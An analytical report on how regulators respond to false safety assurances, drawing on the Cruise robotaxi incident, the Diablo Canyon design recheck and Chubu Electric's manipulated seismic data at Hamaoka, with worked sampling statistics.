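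Cruise paused its driverless cars across the United States on 26 October, including where California's order did not apply. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), filed on 7 November, Cruise recalled the collision software on 950 vehicles. Cruise stated that the car would have stayed still after hitting the pedestrian if it had been running the updated software.

The CPUC took the slower route of ordering Cruise to show cause. Its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), issued on 1 December, accused Cruise of withholding a full account for 15 days. It also said that a blog post in which Cruise claimed to have "proactively shared information" with regulators was misleading. Like the NRC at North Anna, the CPUC counted omissions and did not require intent. If Cruise failed to appear at the hearing, the CPUC would treat the allegations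 as admitted.

In January 2024, Cruise offered $75,000 and better collision reporting, but the judge thought mediation would not be productive (CPUC, 2024). Cruise later raised its offer to $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days, and the CPUC's *Monthly Activity Report* (2024) records a decision on 20 June accepting the modified settlement. Claims Journal (2024) called this the maximum penalty. The $7,500 was the maximum daily rate under the section that allows a fine instead of suspension or revocation, but the December ruling had also cited a law allowing up to $100,000 for each offence. SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident, But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024) criticised the CPUC for rejecting calls for an independent investigation. The criticism seems justified, because officials and Cruise's staff still disagreed about what had happened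 and Quinn Emanuel had heard only one side.

NHTSA's settlement of 26 September 2024 was broader. Cruise paid $1.5 million and accepted at least two years of extra reporting on its operations, software updates and traffic violations. It had also reviewed its earlier crash reports and corrected four of them. In November, federal prosecutors charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record, intending to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Cruise admitted the charge and agreed to pay $500,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years if Cruise cooperated and ran a compliance programme. The admission went further than the January findings of Cruise's own lawyers, Quinn Emanuel, who had concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators.

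The three penalties came to about $2.1 million. SFist reported that Cruise had paid the pedestrian $8 million.

General Motors announced in December 2024 that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business, and Cruise closed without getting its driverless permits back. NHTSA had been investigating since October 2023 whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians. Cruise had identified 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, five of which involved collisions. NHTSA closed the investigation on 14 January 2025. Its *ODI Resume* (2025) cites the recall and the absence of any Cruise systems on public roads. The agency did not judge how the cars behaved around pedestrians more generally.

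### When stopping is proportionate

As a rough test, stopping is worthwhile when *p* × *h* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the probability that the false assurance hides a real danger, *h* is the expected weekly harm from carrying on if it does, and *c* is the weekly cost of stopping. For example, if there is a 10% chance of a defect that would do $50 million of harm a week, stopping is worthwhile if it costs less than $5 million a week. The authority should repeat the comparison as the recheck changes its estimate of *p*.

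At Diablo Canyon in November 1981, the empty reactor posed almost no danger, and the suspension cost PG&E little because the company had already agreed to wait. The majority and Roberts disagreed about who should control the restart and whether the Commission should have to hold a hearing first.

At Cruise, the risk of continuing and the loss from stopping were both much larger, since its cars were driving among pedestrians and its business depended on them. Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* reported Cruise's estimate that, before the software update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. For a fleet driving a million miles a month, that is one every ten months to about eight years, on average. If this had been the only problem, pausing for a few weeks to install the update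 might have been enough.

The DMV was still right to suspend the permits. The estimate came from Cruise, and only after the suspension, when the department had good reason to doubt what the company told it. If Cruise had left out the worst part of this collision, the DMV could not be sure that it knew about other faults. The suspension was also fairly narrow, because Cruise could continue testing with safety drivers. The weakest point in the DMV's case is that it waited 11 days after receiving the full video. Some of that time went to further meetings with Cruise, but the department could probably also have given the company one day to respond in writing.

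An authority should also ask whether a milder measure would work and whether it could check that the company was complying. For example, it can easily check that each car has a safety driver again, but not that the company is keeping a promise to improve its software. The authority should also consider whether stopping is itself safe, since patients who depend on a medicine may suffer if it suddenly becomes unavailable. If it must act before a hearing, it should hold one soon afterwards and put the conditions for restarting in writing, so that delay doesn't turn the suspension into a revocation.

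Wrongly suspending a permit can do lasting damage, because a company can fail during the suspension and lifting it later will not bring the company back. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that Cruise laid off 24% of its staff and cancelled its expansion plans within three months of the collision. The suspension was not the only cause, since Cruise had also halted its cars elsewhere and lost much of its leadership.

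A harsh stop also gives other companies another reason to keep quiet about their mistakes. PG&E disclosed the drawing error while answering an NRC request for information, and lost its licence less than two months later. An authority can limit this effect by accepting a standstill, with written restart conditions, from a company that reports a problem promptly, and reserving immediate suspension for companies that conceal a problem or refuse to stop. The NRC could have done this with PG&E. The DMV had less reason to offer Cruise a standstill, because it learned about the dragging from somebody else.

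## Redoing the design analysis

Suspending the licence kept Diablo Canyon's first reactor empty, but engineers still had to find out whether the plant would withstand an earthquake. They went back through calculations that PG&E and its contractors had produced over about 15 years. By March 1984, when an appeal board within the NRC ruled on the results, PG&E had redone nearly all the earthquake analysis for the first reactor. The board's decision, ALAB-763 (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1984), describes the recheck and the argument over whether it went far enough.

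### The mirror-image error

Equipment in different parts of a building shakes differently in an earthquake. Engineers describe the shaking at each place with a response spectrum, a curve showing how the greatest acceleration of equipment there depends on how fast the equipment naturally sways. To check whether a pipe will hold, an engineer finds its position on a drawing, picks the curve for that position and calculates the stresses.

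At Diablo Canyon, engineers working on the first reactor used a drawing of the second, which was its mirror image. As a result, they applied the wrong curves to some equipment and pipes in the first reactor's annulus, a ring-shaped area inside the reactor building. Their arithmetic may have been faultless, so a reviewer who checked each calculation against its own inputs would probably have missed the mistake. Catching it required asking where the drawing came from. The extent of the problem was hard to determine because any calculation at the plant might have relied on the wrong version of a drawing or other input.

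### What the NRC required

The NRC's suspension order covered the earthquake-related work that contractors had done before June 1978. PG&E had to arrange an independent design verification programme, a recheck of the design's calculations, inputs and controls. Reviewers would first compare the quality assurance procedures of PG&E and each contractor with the federal criteria, then check whether the companies had followed those procedures. They would also map the "design chain", every point at which PG&E's design groups and a contractor exchanged information. For the mirror-image error, this map would show who issued the drawing, who received it and who should have noticed that it was for the wrong reactor.

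The NRC next asked for "a suitable number" of sample calculations, particularly in areas where the first reviews had found weak controls. PG&E had to propose the number and the rules for enlarging the sample if problems appeared, and the NRC had to approve those rules. Settling such rules early is important because a company that waits until it has seen an error can usually find a reason to call it isolated. Finally, PG&E had to report the basic cause of every design error, how significant it was and when any repairs would be finished.

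The same day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff sent a letter, *Diablo Canyon Unit 1* (1981), widening the recheck to include contractors' work unrelated to earthquakes, PG&E's own design work and all contracts after January 1978. PG&E had to supply the results under oath or affirmation before it could run the reactor above 5% of full power. The staff would accept a sample of activities for PG&E's own work and the newer contracts.

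The staff had chosen 1978 as a dividing line because PG&E's control of its contractors looked weakest before then. But Dircks (1982), the NRC's executive director, reported to the commissioners in *Diablo Canyon Design Verification Program* that PG&E now thought there was probably no sharp distinction between earlier and later work. An authority has to set the limits of a recheck before it knows what caused the errors, so it should treat those limits as provisional. The NRC had done this by reserving the right to add requirements as results came in.

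### Finding and classifying errors

PG&E hired a group of outside engineering firms, managed by Teledyne Engineering Services, to run the programme. In *Diablo Canyon License Suspension*, Zerbe (1983) sent the commissioners the firms' written testimony on their methods. The firms first decided which of the 61 contractors PG&E had used for safety-related services to investigate. They excluded 43 that had not contributed significantly to the final design and another nine for other reasons, such as an earlier NRC audit of the same work, which left nine.

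A sample calculation could be fairly simple. To check a tank, engineers visited the plant to confirm where it stood and how it was fixed to the floor. They treated it as a single weight on a spring to estimate how fast it would sway, and read the matching acceleration off the response spectrum. They calculated the stresses at the points most likely to fail and compared them with the permitted limits. A second engineer checked each step. Dircks's staff audited this work and found it generally more thorough than PG&E's original design calculations.

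Whenever something failed a check or remained unexplained, the firms opened a numbered file. They opened about 300, but many turned out not to involve an error. For example, some circuit breakers were labeled with a capacity of 33,000 amperes, but calculations showed that the breakers might have to interrupt 39,000. The manufacturer then produced test results from 1976 showing that the breakers could handle 45,000, and the firms accepted this. The firms put each confirmed error in one of four classes.

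| Class | What was wrong | What would resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Safety-related equipment exceeded a design criterion or operating limit | A physical change to the plant, or a new operating procedure |
| B | Safety-related equipment exceeded a design criterion or operating limit | More realistic calculations, or new tests |
| C | Someone had engineered or installed safety-related equipment incorrectly, but it exceeded no criterion or limit | No physical change needed |
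| D | The error did not affect safety-related equipment | No physical change needed |

The firms never used Class D. They had a separate label, "deviation", for a departure from standard procedure that was not a mistake.

These classes do not measure how dangerous an error was. A Class A error could be a bracket that needed an extra bolt, and the NRC's staff testified that the vast majority of Class A errors at Diablo Canyon were relatively minor. The staff also said that Class B errors had little or no safety significance in themselves, since better calculations showed the equipment to be sound. That reasoning works for judging whether a particular pipe will hold. It is less reassuring about the designer, because in both classes the original analysis had failed to show what PG&E said it showed. An authority deciding how far to trust the remaining calculations should give a Class B error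 nearly as much weight as a Class A error.

The firms also looked for the cause of each error to work out where else to check. A clerical error may affect one pipe, while a faulty computer program affects every calculation that used it. Apart from some isolated mistakes, they traced the errors mainly to poor control of information passed between groups and inadequate records of the original and revised designs. Both problems were made worse because PG&E had designed the plant's safety systems for earthquakes twice, many years apart and to two sets of criteria, while the methods of analysis were changing.

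Opponents of the plant argued that the list of causes should have included PG&E managers' attitude to quality assurance. The board agreed that the managers could not escape responsibility, but did not think the omission undermined the recheck.

### From sampling to starting again

In their first samples, the firms analysed three tanks and saw no need to check more, but they raised about 40 issues from ten analyses of large pipes and about ten from three runs of small pipe. By 24 September 1982, according to Dircks, the firms had raised 199 concerns, of which 13 were Class A or B errors. PG&E's own review had found 27 such errors, some of which overlapped with the firms' findings. The company had already made 344 modifications, 257 of them to pipe supports. PG&E maintained that none of the problems would have stopped equipment from functioning in the earthquake the company had to plan for,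 a magnitude 7.5 on the nearby Hosgri fault. Even so, the NRC's staff had expected fewer errors and open questions.

The staff had also asked Brookhaven National Laboratory to analyse the annulus and two piping systems independently. Brookhaven found discrepancies, unrelated to the mirror-image drawing, in how PG&E had calculated weights, modelled the structure and smoothed the response spectra.

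Under their rules, the firms did further checks on any item that failed its criteria. They drew new samples if they could not explain a discrepancy, or if they found serious weaknesses in the quality controls of a contractor whose work was not in the first sample. If an error might recur elsewhere, they investigated its effect on other systems. For large pipes, they proposed five more analyses and recommended that PG&E review all its piping drawings.

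In the summer of 1982, PG&E decided instead to re-evaluate the entire earthquake design of everything important to safety. It assigned the work to its joint project team with the Bechtel Power Corporation, which it had brought in to help finish the plant. According to the appeal board, PG&E wanted to save time and have the best chance of NRC approval. The decision made sense because, when ten analyses have raised 40 issues, further sampling mostly confirms that there is a problem, and engineers will have to redo much of the work anyway.

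The project team was about to replace the old calculations, so the outside firms switched to checking the new ones. For the containment shell, for example, which has to hold in pressure after an accident, they first compared the team's plans with the requirements in the licence application, then reviewed its methods and assumptions. Next, they obtained an index of all the team's calculations for the building and checked that nothing was missing. From this they selected the calculations for the general shell and for two places that usually limit its strength, around the equipment hatch and where the wall meets the base. Across the plant, they examined about 200 packages of calculations in detail. One of the firms sent the project team almost 1,200 requests for information.

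Sometimes the engineers could not fully trust the original data, but could show that errors in it would make little difference. Harding Lawson, a contractor, had measured the ground under the auxiliary building without a quality assurance programme. Engineers can express the stiffness of rock as the speed at which certain vibrations travel through it, here about 2,775 feet per second. The project team repeated its analysis with speeds from 2,000 to 6,000 feet per second. The stresses in the walls changed little, and were generally highest at the original figure. Even a large error in Harding Lawson's measurements would therefore not have made the walls unsafe. The outside firms still checked the soil data themselves, and found it reasonable.

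The new analysis led to thousands of minor modifications, mostly to steel frames and to the supports for pipes, cables and instruments. A single mistake could lead to many modifications, because many similar parts rely on the same response spectrum, and correcting that curve can change the requirements for all of them. One piping design might also appear hundreds of times in the plant. In some cases, PG&E modified equipment that it thought more detailed calculations would have shown to be acceptable.

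Even in this redesign, the project team used some sampling, with about 80 analyses to cover some 1,550 spans of small pipe. California's governor, George Deukmejian, who took part in the case, objected to such gaps. The board replied that not every repetition of the same design needed testing. It concluded that the combined work of the project team and the outside firms had given the earthquake design more scrutiny than a normal quality assurance programme would have.

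### Sampling the rest of the plant

PG&E never redid all of the non-seismic design, which includes cooling, electrical supply and fire protection. The outside firms chose three systems and checked each completely. One supplies water to the steam generators when the main supply fails, another ventilates and pressurises the control room, and the third distributes electricity at 4,160 volts. Different PG&E engineering groups had designed them, so the checks covered the work of every group responsible for such systems. The firms also checked contractors' analyses of radiation doses and of the heat, pressure and humidity that equipment would have to survive, each of which applied to many systems.

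When an error found in one system might also exist in others, the project team searched for it across the plant. For example, the firms found that the spacing of some electrical cables for the control room's ventilation did not meet the design criteria, so the team checked cable spacing in every safety-related system that PG&E had designed.

In a more serious case, Nuclear Services Corporation, which had criticised Pullman's work in its 1977 audit, had calculated how hot the surrounding rooms would become after a steam pipe broke. The outside engineers made their own calculations from the plant drawings before looking at the old ones, and got higher temperatures and pressures. They traced the difference to inappropriate input data and a computer program that could not properly model adjoining rooms. The project team redid all calculations of this type with another program. The outside firms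 checked a sample of the results, and the NRC's staff tested the new program against one of their own.

PG&E's application also required protection against jet impingement, which happens when a pipe bursts and the escaping steam or water damages nearby equipment. The reviewers found no record that anyone had analysed this for the safety equipment inside the containment building. The project team then did an extensive analysis but left out three pipes, because it had read the application as covering only pipes that were both hotter than 200°F and pressurised above 275 pounds per square inch. The board decided that either condition was enough and ordered PG&E to analyse the three pipes before commercial operation. A PG&E witness had testified that engineers had "looked at" them informally, but the board did not accept this as a substitute for analysis.

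The outside firms wrote 63 interim reports and a four-volume final report. The non-seismic review led to only a few modifications, such as rerouting circuits and strengthening doors.

A PG&E witness estimated that 75% of the engineering work had been checked, but admitted that the figure was uncertain. The plant's opponents calculated that the outside firms had reviewed only 23% of the design elements. The board pointed out that these percentages measure different things, and that the opponents had left out the project team's own review, which covered part of every system PG&E had designed. The board thought the exact share mattered less than whether the checks had tested every part of the design process.

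However, the NRC's staff found a mistake in the component cooling water system, which was not one of the three systems that the outside firms checked from top to bottom. PG&E had concluded that the system, which ultimately releases its heat into the Pacific, would work with ocean water as warm as 70°F, but had not considered the worst combination of an accident and an equipment failure. When the staff did so, the limit fell to 64°F. PG&E had to monitor the ocean temperature and start using a second heat exchanger as the water approached that limit, or shut the plant down if the second one was unavailable. The mistake was easy to fix, but it shows that an important assumption could still be wrong in a system outside the main sample.

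### The standard of "adequate confidence"

San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, other local opponents, and the governor had asked the appeal board to reopen the licensing case. The board agreed in April 1983 and heard evidence from 43 witnesses over 15 days that autumn.

By then PG&E admitted that its design controls had been deficient. The board therefore asked instead whether the recheck had shown the design to be correct, in effect letting the recheck substitute for the failed controls. It took its test from the federal quality assurance criteria, which are meant to provide "adequate confidence" that each safety-related part of a plant "will perform satisfactorily in service". PG&E had to show that it more likely than not met this test.

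The opponents argued that the plant did not meet its licensing criteria, because even PG&E's witnesses accepted that some errors probably remained in the parts nobody had reviewed. The board called this a demand for perfection and said PG&E should not have to guarantee an error-free design, since even a working quality assurance programme cannot do that. The witnesses had also said that any remaining errors were very unlikely to affect safety.

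Holding PG&E to the same standard as other plants would be fair if the recheck had restored the confidence that PG&E's failed controls should have provided. It probably did so for the earthquake design. The case is weaker for the rest of the design, where the board relied on expert opinion that the errors found were minor and had no formal analysis of how much they added to the risk. The board itself was puzzled that PG&E, having reviewed so much, had not reviewed everything and ended the speculation.

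The recheck also left out the equipment that Westinghouse had designed, because the board was satisfied with Westinghouse's own quality assurance, which the NRC had audited repeatedly. The outside firms did not verify the second reactor either. PG&E was to work out which of the first reactor's problems applied there, and the board postponed its ruling on that unit. The board also warned that it might have to revise its findings on the first reactor. Engineers who had formerly worked at the site had recently said under oath that there were further design deficiencies, and the NRC's staff was still investigating the small pipes.

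### The dispute over how to choose a sample

The opponents' main technical objection was that the outside firms had chosen their non-seismic samples by judgement, and that such samples cannot support any statistical conclusion about the unchecked work. The opponents wanted PG&E either to draw a random sample from all the design decisions or to review every one.

PG&E's expert, Stanley Kaplan, an engineer and applied mathematician, tried to estimate the error rate anyway, using Bayesian methods, which start from an initial estimate and revise it as evidence comes in. Two experts for the other side, Apostolakis and Samaniego, rejected his figures because the sample was not random. Kaplan himself advised taking them with "a large grain of salt". The board decided it did not need to settle the matter.

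The outside firms had planned to have a statistical expert evaluate the finished programme, but dropped the idea after the NRC's staff described rigorous statistical techniques as "largely inappropriate" for this kind of work. In the testimony that Zerbe circulated, three staff members argued that errors differ greatly in importance, so counting them is a poor way to judge safety. They thought it more useful to have experienced engineers pick the samples that best show how the designers made their decisions.

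The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's appeal board largely agreed. Nobody had determined an acceptable rate of design errors for a nuclear plant, so the board would have had no standard for judging an estimate of that rate. Drawing a random sample would first have required listing and sorting many thousands of design decisions, which nobody had done for a nuclear plant. The board also thought random selection could be a poor way to test how systems affect one another.

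Judgement is better than random sampling for finding errors when the engineers know where to look. Suppose a plant has 1,000 calculations, ten of them wrong, and all ten are among the 50 that used data from another firm. A random sample of 59 would have only about a 46% chance of including any of the ten. An engineer who suspected errors in how data passed between the firms could check those 50 and find all ten errors.

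But the opponents were right that targeted checks do not show how many errors remain elsewhere. If the engineer is wrong about where errors occur, the checks may find none even though other parts of the design contain them. PG&E could have used both methods. After the targeted checks, the outside firms could have drawn a few dozen calculations at random from those that nobody had reviewed. The board had a good point that listing every design decision would be difficult, but calculations are easier to list, and the project team had produced such indexes for its earthquake work, though the older records may have been in worse order. PG&E would still have needed engineering judgement, but a random sample would have tested the judgement that few errors remained.

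### What a clean random sample shows

Suppose that a fraction *p* of a large set of items is defective, and that an inspector picks *n* of them at random. The chance of finding no defects is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 5% are defective and the inspector checks 59, this is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%, and it is lower if more are defective. Statisticians therefore say that finding no defects in 59 items gives 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the whole set are defective.

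Having 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the items are defective doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the plant is sound, because that chance also depends on what the inspector knew beforehand. If there are 10,000 items, nearly 500 could still be defective. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1% are defective, the inspector needs 299 clean results. To show that fewer than one in 1,000 are defective, the inspector needs about 3,000.

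The sample has to grow if the inspector finds a defect. A plan that allows one defect needs 93 items to support the same 5% claim, and a plan that allows two needs 124. The inspector should choose between these plans before starting. An inspector who checks 59 items, finds one defect and only then adds another 34 gives the plant a second chance to pass. If 5% of the items are defective, this raises the plant's chance of passing from 4.8% to about 7.5%. That is another reason to ask for the enlargement rules in advance, as the NRC did.

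The formula also counts every defect equally and doesn't account for whether defects could cause failures at the same time. Ten supports that share the same mistake could all fail within seconds in an earthquake, yet they make up the same percentage as ten unrelated defects that might never matter at the same time.

The formula does not apply to the project team's check of the supports for instrument tubing. The plant had many supports, built to only a few basic designs. The team analysed 88 of them and found two inadequate. If it had picked the 88 at random, the result would have given 95% confidence that fewer than about 7% of all the supports were defective. But it had deliberately chosen the worst cases, along with others whose conditions covered the rest of the plant. The true rate was therefore probably lower, though there is no formula for how much lower. If the team had misjudged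 which supports were worst, the rate could have been higher.

Both failures involved the same cantilevered arrangement, in which a support is fixed at one end only. The team examined every tubing support in the plant for that arrangement and found no other deficient ones. This complete search was more useful than estimating a failure rate from a sample, and it was probably the best feature of the programme. But such a search works only if engineers understand why the first items failed, and this one would not have found a support that was weak for some other reason.

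### When someone has chosen what to report

By choosing worst cases, the project team made the supports look worse than they were. A company that wants to pass can instead choose cases that make its work look better than it is. If 300 of its 1,000 calculations are wrong and it knows which, it can hand over 59 correct ones and the authority will find no errors. The authority would also find none if three or 900 of the 1,000 were wrong, so the result is not evidence about the other 941.

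The problem remains if the authority picks its own sample from a file that the company has already filtered. If 20% of the original results are bad and the company removes nine out of ten of these, about 2.4% of the results left in the file will be bad. A random sample of 59 would then have nearly a one in four chance of containing no bad results, compared with about one in 500,000 if it were drawn from the full set. A larger sample would measure the file more precisely, but would still underestimate the original rate of bad results by a factor of about eight.

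This can happen even when the company is honest. Engineers may discard a failed test because they blame the equipment, or repeat a calculation until it gives an acceptable answer and keep only the last version. The usual formulas for sampling error assume that a bad result is as likely to reach the inspector as a good one. Selective reporting makes this assumption false, and the error it introduces may be much larger than the calculated sampling error.

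To find missing analyses, an authority needs a list of everything that should exist, drawn from something other than the results the company chose to submit. The list might be based on the requirements in the application, the equipment on site or the original test logs. The reviewers at Diablo Canyon found that the jet analysis was missing because they started from what PG&E had promised in its application and asked to see the work. Sampling PG&E's existing calculations would not have revealed the gap, because there was no jet calculation to sample.

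## Inspecting the site, the product and the original records

Engineers who redo a calculation usually start from inputs they did not produce. At Diablo Canyon, they recalculated how buildings, pipes and supports would respond to an earthquake on the Hosgri fault, but they accepted the existing figure for the earthquake's strength. If somebody had falsified that figure, the new calculations would have been as wrong as the old ones, and more convincing because two groups of engineers would have agreed.

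Inspectors can look for this kind of falsehood by copying the original records before anyone alters them and asking the people who made them what they did. They can also compare the finished plant with the drawings used in the calculations. In July 1979, for example, the NRC told reactor operators to check that the pipes in their plants matched the pipes in their earthquake analyses. If inspectors can test the product directly, they can choose a test that its maker did not expect.

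Regulators need a right of entry to carry out these inspections. American reactor rules require applicants and licensees to open their records and premises to the NRC. They also forbid plant staff from telling others that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to. In Japan, nuclear inspections are compulsory and a company that refuses to cooperate faces penalties, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The Japanese regulator used this power in January 2026 against Chubu Electric Power, the owner of the Hamaoka plant.

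### How Chubu chose its earthquakes

Hamaoka is on the Pacific coast of central Japan, near the Nankai Trough, where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. Chubu shut down its reactors there at the government's request after the 2011 Fukushima disaster. It applied in 2014 and 2015 for a safety review by the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), Japan's nuclear regulator, in order to restart two of them.

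Much of such a review depends on the design basis ground motion, the strongest shaking that the plant must withstand. One way to estimate it is with a computer program that models a fault and adds up the effects of many small earthquakes along it. Nobody can know exactly how a future rupture will spread, so the program fills in those details with random numbers. Each run produces a different wave, a record of how the ground would move over time. Chubu told the NRA that for each case it ran the program 20 times, averaged the 20 response spectra and chose the wave whose spectrum was closest to the average as the representative. It presented 225 representative waves, covering different faults and assumptions.

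Chubu Electric's *Report on Inappropriate Conduct in Setting the Design Basis Ground Motion at Hamaoka* (2026), which it submitted to the government on 31 March, describes two other methods the company had used to choose the representative waves. In one, which was in use by about 2012, staff generated many sets of 20 waves, for example 100 sets, and chose the set whose representative wave they preferred.

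The other method dates from 2018. That May, the NRA told Chubu to include A-17, a fault near the plant, and to assume that earthquakes could begin closer to the surface than the 8 kilometres Chubu had proposed. Chubu settled on 5 kilometres, a more severe assumption. Staff later told lawyers that none of the sets then gave a suitable representative. So they loaded every wave, perhaps 2,000 of them, into a spreadsheet and kept those that stayed within a design curve Chubu had already drawn up. They picked one of these, then picked 19 others so that the first would be the closest to the average.

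For some earthquakes involving several faults at once, staff also consulted the colleagues who designed the plant's equipment and buildings before choosing a wave, so the designers had a say in which wave their own designs would have to withstand.

In *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion*, an article for a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, Kamisawa (2026) guesses that Chubu wanted to avoid greatly exceeding its proposed limit of 1,200 gal of horizontal shaking. The acceleration due to gravity is about 980 gal. Chubu's description of its spreadsheet supports the guess, since staff used the existing curve as a filter.

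### Making a weak wave look average

Suppose, for example, that a program has produced 100 waves, each described only by its peak acceleration. The peaks run from 610 to 1,600 gal in steps of 10, and their average is 1,105. If the company drew 20 of these waves at random, their average would usually be between about 990 and 1,220, and the representative wave would be close to that average.

But the company wants the representative wave to be 800, because its plant could withstand that without expensive changes. It takes the 800 wave first, then adds the ten waves from 650 to 740 and the nine from 860 to 940. These 20 waves average 792.5. The 800 wave is only 7.5 away and no other is within 50, so the company can truthfully say it chose the wave closest to the average.

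A reviewer who receives only these 20 waves can repeat the arithmetic and find nothing wrong, but one who receives all 100 will notice that the company used none of the 66 waves above 940. The chance that 20 waves drawn at random would average 792.5 or less is well under one in a million.

Choosing among whole sets lowers the average less than choosing individual waves. If the company generated 100 new sets of 20 waves from the same range and kept the set with the lowest average, that average would typically be about 940. To reach 800, it would have to pick the waves individually. This fits the staff's account of why they changed methods after the A-17 fault made the assumed earthquakes more severe.

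The program's complete output, including the unused waves, is the most useful record for exposing either method. The starting values for the random numbers are almost as useful, since a reviewer can enter them to reproduce each wave and check whether all 20 belong to the same run. The company's emails to the contractor that ran the program would show what the company asked for, and dated copies of the spreadsheet would show whether it chose the representative wave first. One document reproduced in Chubu's report includes a plain note that somebody had swapped waves.

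A regulator could also run the program itself. In the example, 20 new waves with fresh random numbers would average about 1,100, which is obviously different from 792.5. The regulator would need only a description of the model from the company.

### Asking for the originals

The NRA did not discover the manipulation during its review. It broadly accepted Chubu's ground motion estimate in September 2023, after at least 21 review meetings about it. In October 2024, it accepted the company's estimate of the largest tsunami, according to The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data* (2026). Hiroshi Yamagata, a safety engineer at Nagaoka University of Technology, told the newspaper that the work was so specialised that few people inside the company could oversee it.

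In February 2025, an outside source contacted the NRA through its whistleblower system. The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant May See New Screenings amid Data Fraud Scandal* (2026) reports that the NRA's staff interviewed the source and then met Chubu several times. The company's timeline shows that the early meetings achieved little. After the first, on 21 May, Chubu's staff told the president that they could explain everything technically, and did not mention any suspicion of misconduct.

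At the fourth meeting, on 30 October, the NRA asked for the contracts showing what Chubu had told its contractor to do, and for the contractor's reports. It also asked to check the originals. Within four weeks, the department responsible told Chubu's compliance staff that the reports showed the practice of choosing among sets, and that it had no reasonable explanation. Chubu admitted the misconduct to the NRA on 18 December and to the public on 5 January 2026. The request for original documents had led to an admission in seven weeks, after more than five months of explanations without one.

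The NRA could probably have asked for these documents in May. It may have wanted to understand the whistleblower's technical claims first, or to avoid revealing who had made them, though reviewers routinely request contractor reports, so asking need not have identified anyone. Kamisawa argues that the NRA should have checked the supporting data even earlier, during the original review.

### The halted review and the inspection

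On 14 January 2026, the NRA ordered Chubu to report on the facts, the causes and any similar cases. It issued the order under Japan's reactor regulation law, under which a company can be punished for refusing to report or for reporting falsely. The industry ministry had already demanded a report under a separate electricity law.

The Nuclear Regulation Authority also stopped all meetings on the restart applications because it could no longer trust the documents under review. Its chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, had told staff not to wait for the company's own investigation. The regulator froze Hamaoka's other pending applications, except those that would directly reduce risk. It would still consider new applications needed to keep safety equipment working, dismantle old reactors safely, improve security or meet international commitments. These exceptions are sensible because a complete freeze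 could have left the plant less safe.

Inspectors began work on 26 January and visited Chubu's head office in Nagoya, where they examined documents and interviewed staff to check whether the company had followed its approved safety rules when it prepared the documents for the review. Inspecting the reactors alone would have revealed little, because the evidence of this falsehood was in files and in people's memories.

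Chubu's March report shows how the work fell outside the company's quality assurance. Chubu treated the ground motion as an input to the design rather than part of it, so its design controls did not apply. Staff gave the contractor detailed instructions in meetings and emails without issuing a formal specification. A few people in one department reviewed the choice of waves and did not record their reasons.

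In June 2018, after the NRA complained that Chubu's documents lacked necessary evidence, the company appointed experienced specialists from outside the earthquake team to check them. No rule required the person approving a document to confirm that anyone had dealt with the specialists' comments. Staff began picking waves individually that year. From August, people inside the department repeatedly objected that the documents did not describe what the team was doing, but nobody corrected the documents.

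### Rewriting the records

The inspectors' main finding, at the start of July, was that Chubu had gone back and collected or rewritten data connected with 69 of the 225 cases after questioning began in May 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In some cases staff had chosen from nearly 30,000 data points. Yamanaka said he suspected a cover-up and told the NRA's staff to find out whether executives were involved. Adnkronos' *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026) also describes the 69 cases as a continuation of the fraud after the hearings had started.

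The NRA started its inspection more than eight months after its first call to Chubu. During that time the company knew what interested the regulator and still held most of the evidence. An authority that suspects false data should therefore secure the records before it explains why it wants them, or at least on the same day.

The licensing authority can order the company to stop deleting or changing relevant files. Its technicians can then copy whole disks and email accounts, including backups and the dates of each change. For every copied file, they can calculate a cryptographic hash, a short string that will almost certainly change if anyone alters even one character. If a different version turns up later, they can use the hash to show that it doesn't match the file they copied. They should also copy the contractor's files, because the company may find it harder to rewrite records on somebody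 else's computers.

Such an order can preserve only records that still exist. Chubu reported that its contractor's reports did not contain the rejected waves, so it could not reconstruct how staff had chosen among the sets. A regulator can reduce this problem by requiring companies from the outset to keep unused results and the starting values for random numbers, since electronic storage costs little compared with repeating eight years of review meetings.

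The regulator's own records also need protection. Shimbun Akahata's *Official Document Altered with AI* (2026) reports that the NRA's secretariat apologised in early December after Kotaro Tatsumi, a member of parliament, said the secretariat had used AI to alter material about Hamaoka that it was giving to a legislator. The newspaper belongs to Tatsumi's party, the Japanese Communist Party. The incident did not affect the evidence against Chubu, but it was awkward for an agency investigating altered documents.

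### From documents to interviews

In March, Chubu could use its documents to classify only some of the cases. The contractor's reports showed that staff had chosen among many sets in at least 105 cases and picked individual waves in at least three. In another 40, they had reused random numbers from a related earthquake model. The documents did not show what had happened in the remaining 77.

In interviews, staff said they had picked individual waves in about 80 cases, but the documents confirmed only three. Staff may misremember or shift blame to colleagues, so an inspector should not accept the higher number without other evidence. But an inspector who relied on the documents alone would have thought this more blatant method was rare.

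Chubu also searched for similar misconduct elsewhere in its application for the fourth reactor. Staff compared about 44,000 pages submitted to the NRA with the supporting evidence, and checked about 78,000 pages of that evidence for signs of improper instructions. They had found nothing by the end of March. This is weaker evidence than it may seem from the page counts, because the groups that had written the documents did the first check, and other groups in the same division had not yet repeated the comparison with the evidence. Chubu acknowledged that the search could not detect misconduct that left no trace in the technical documents.

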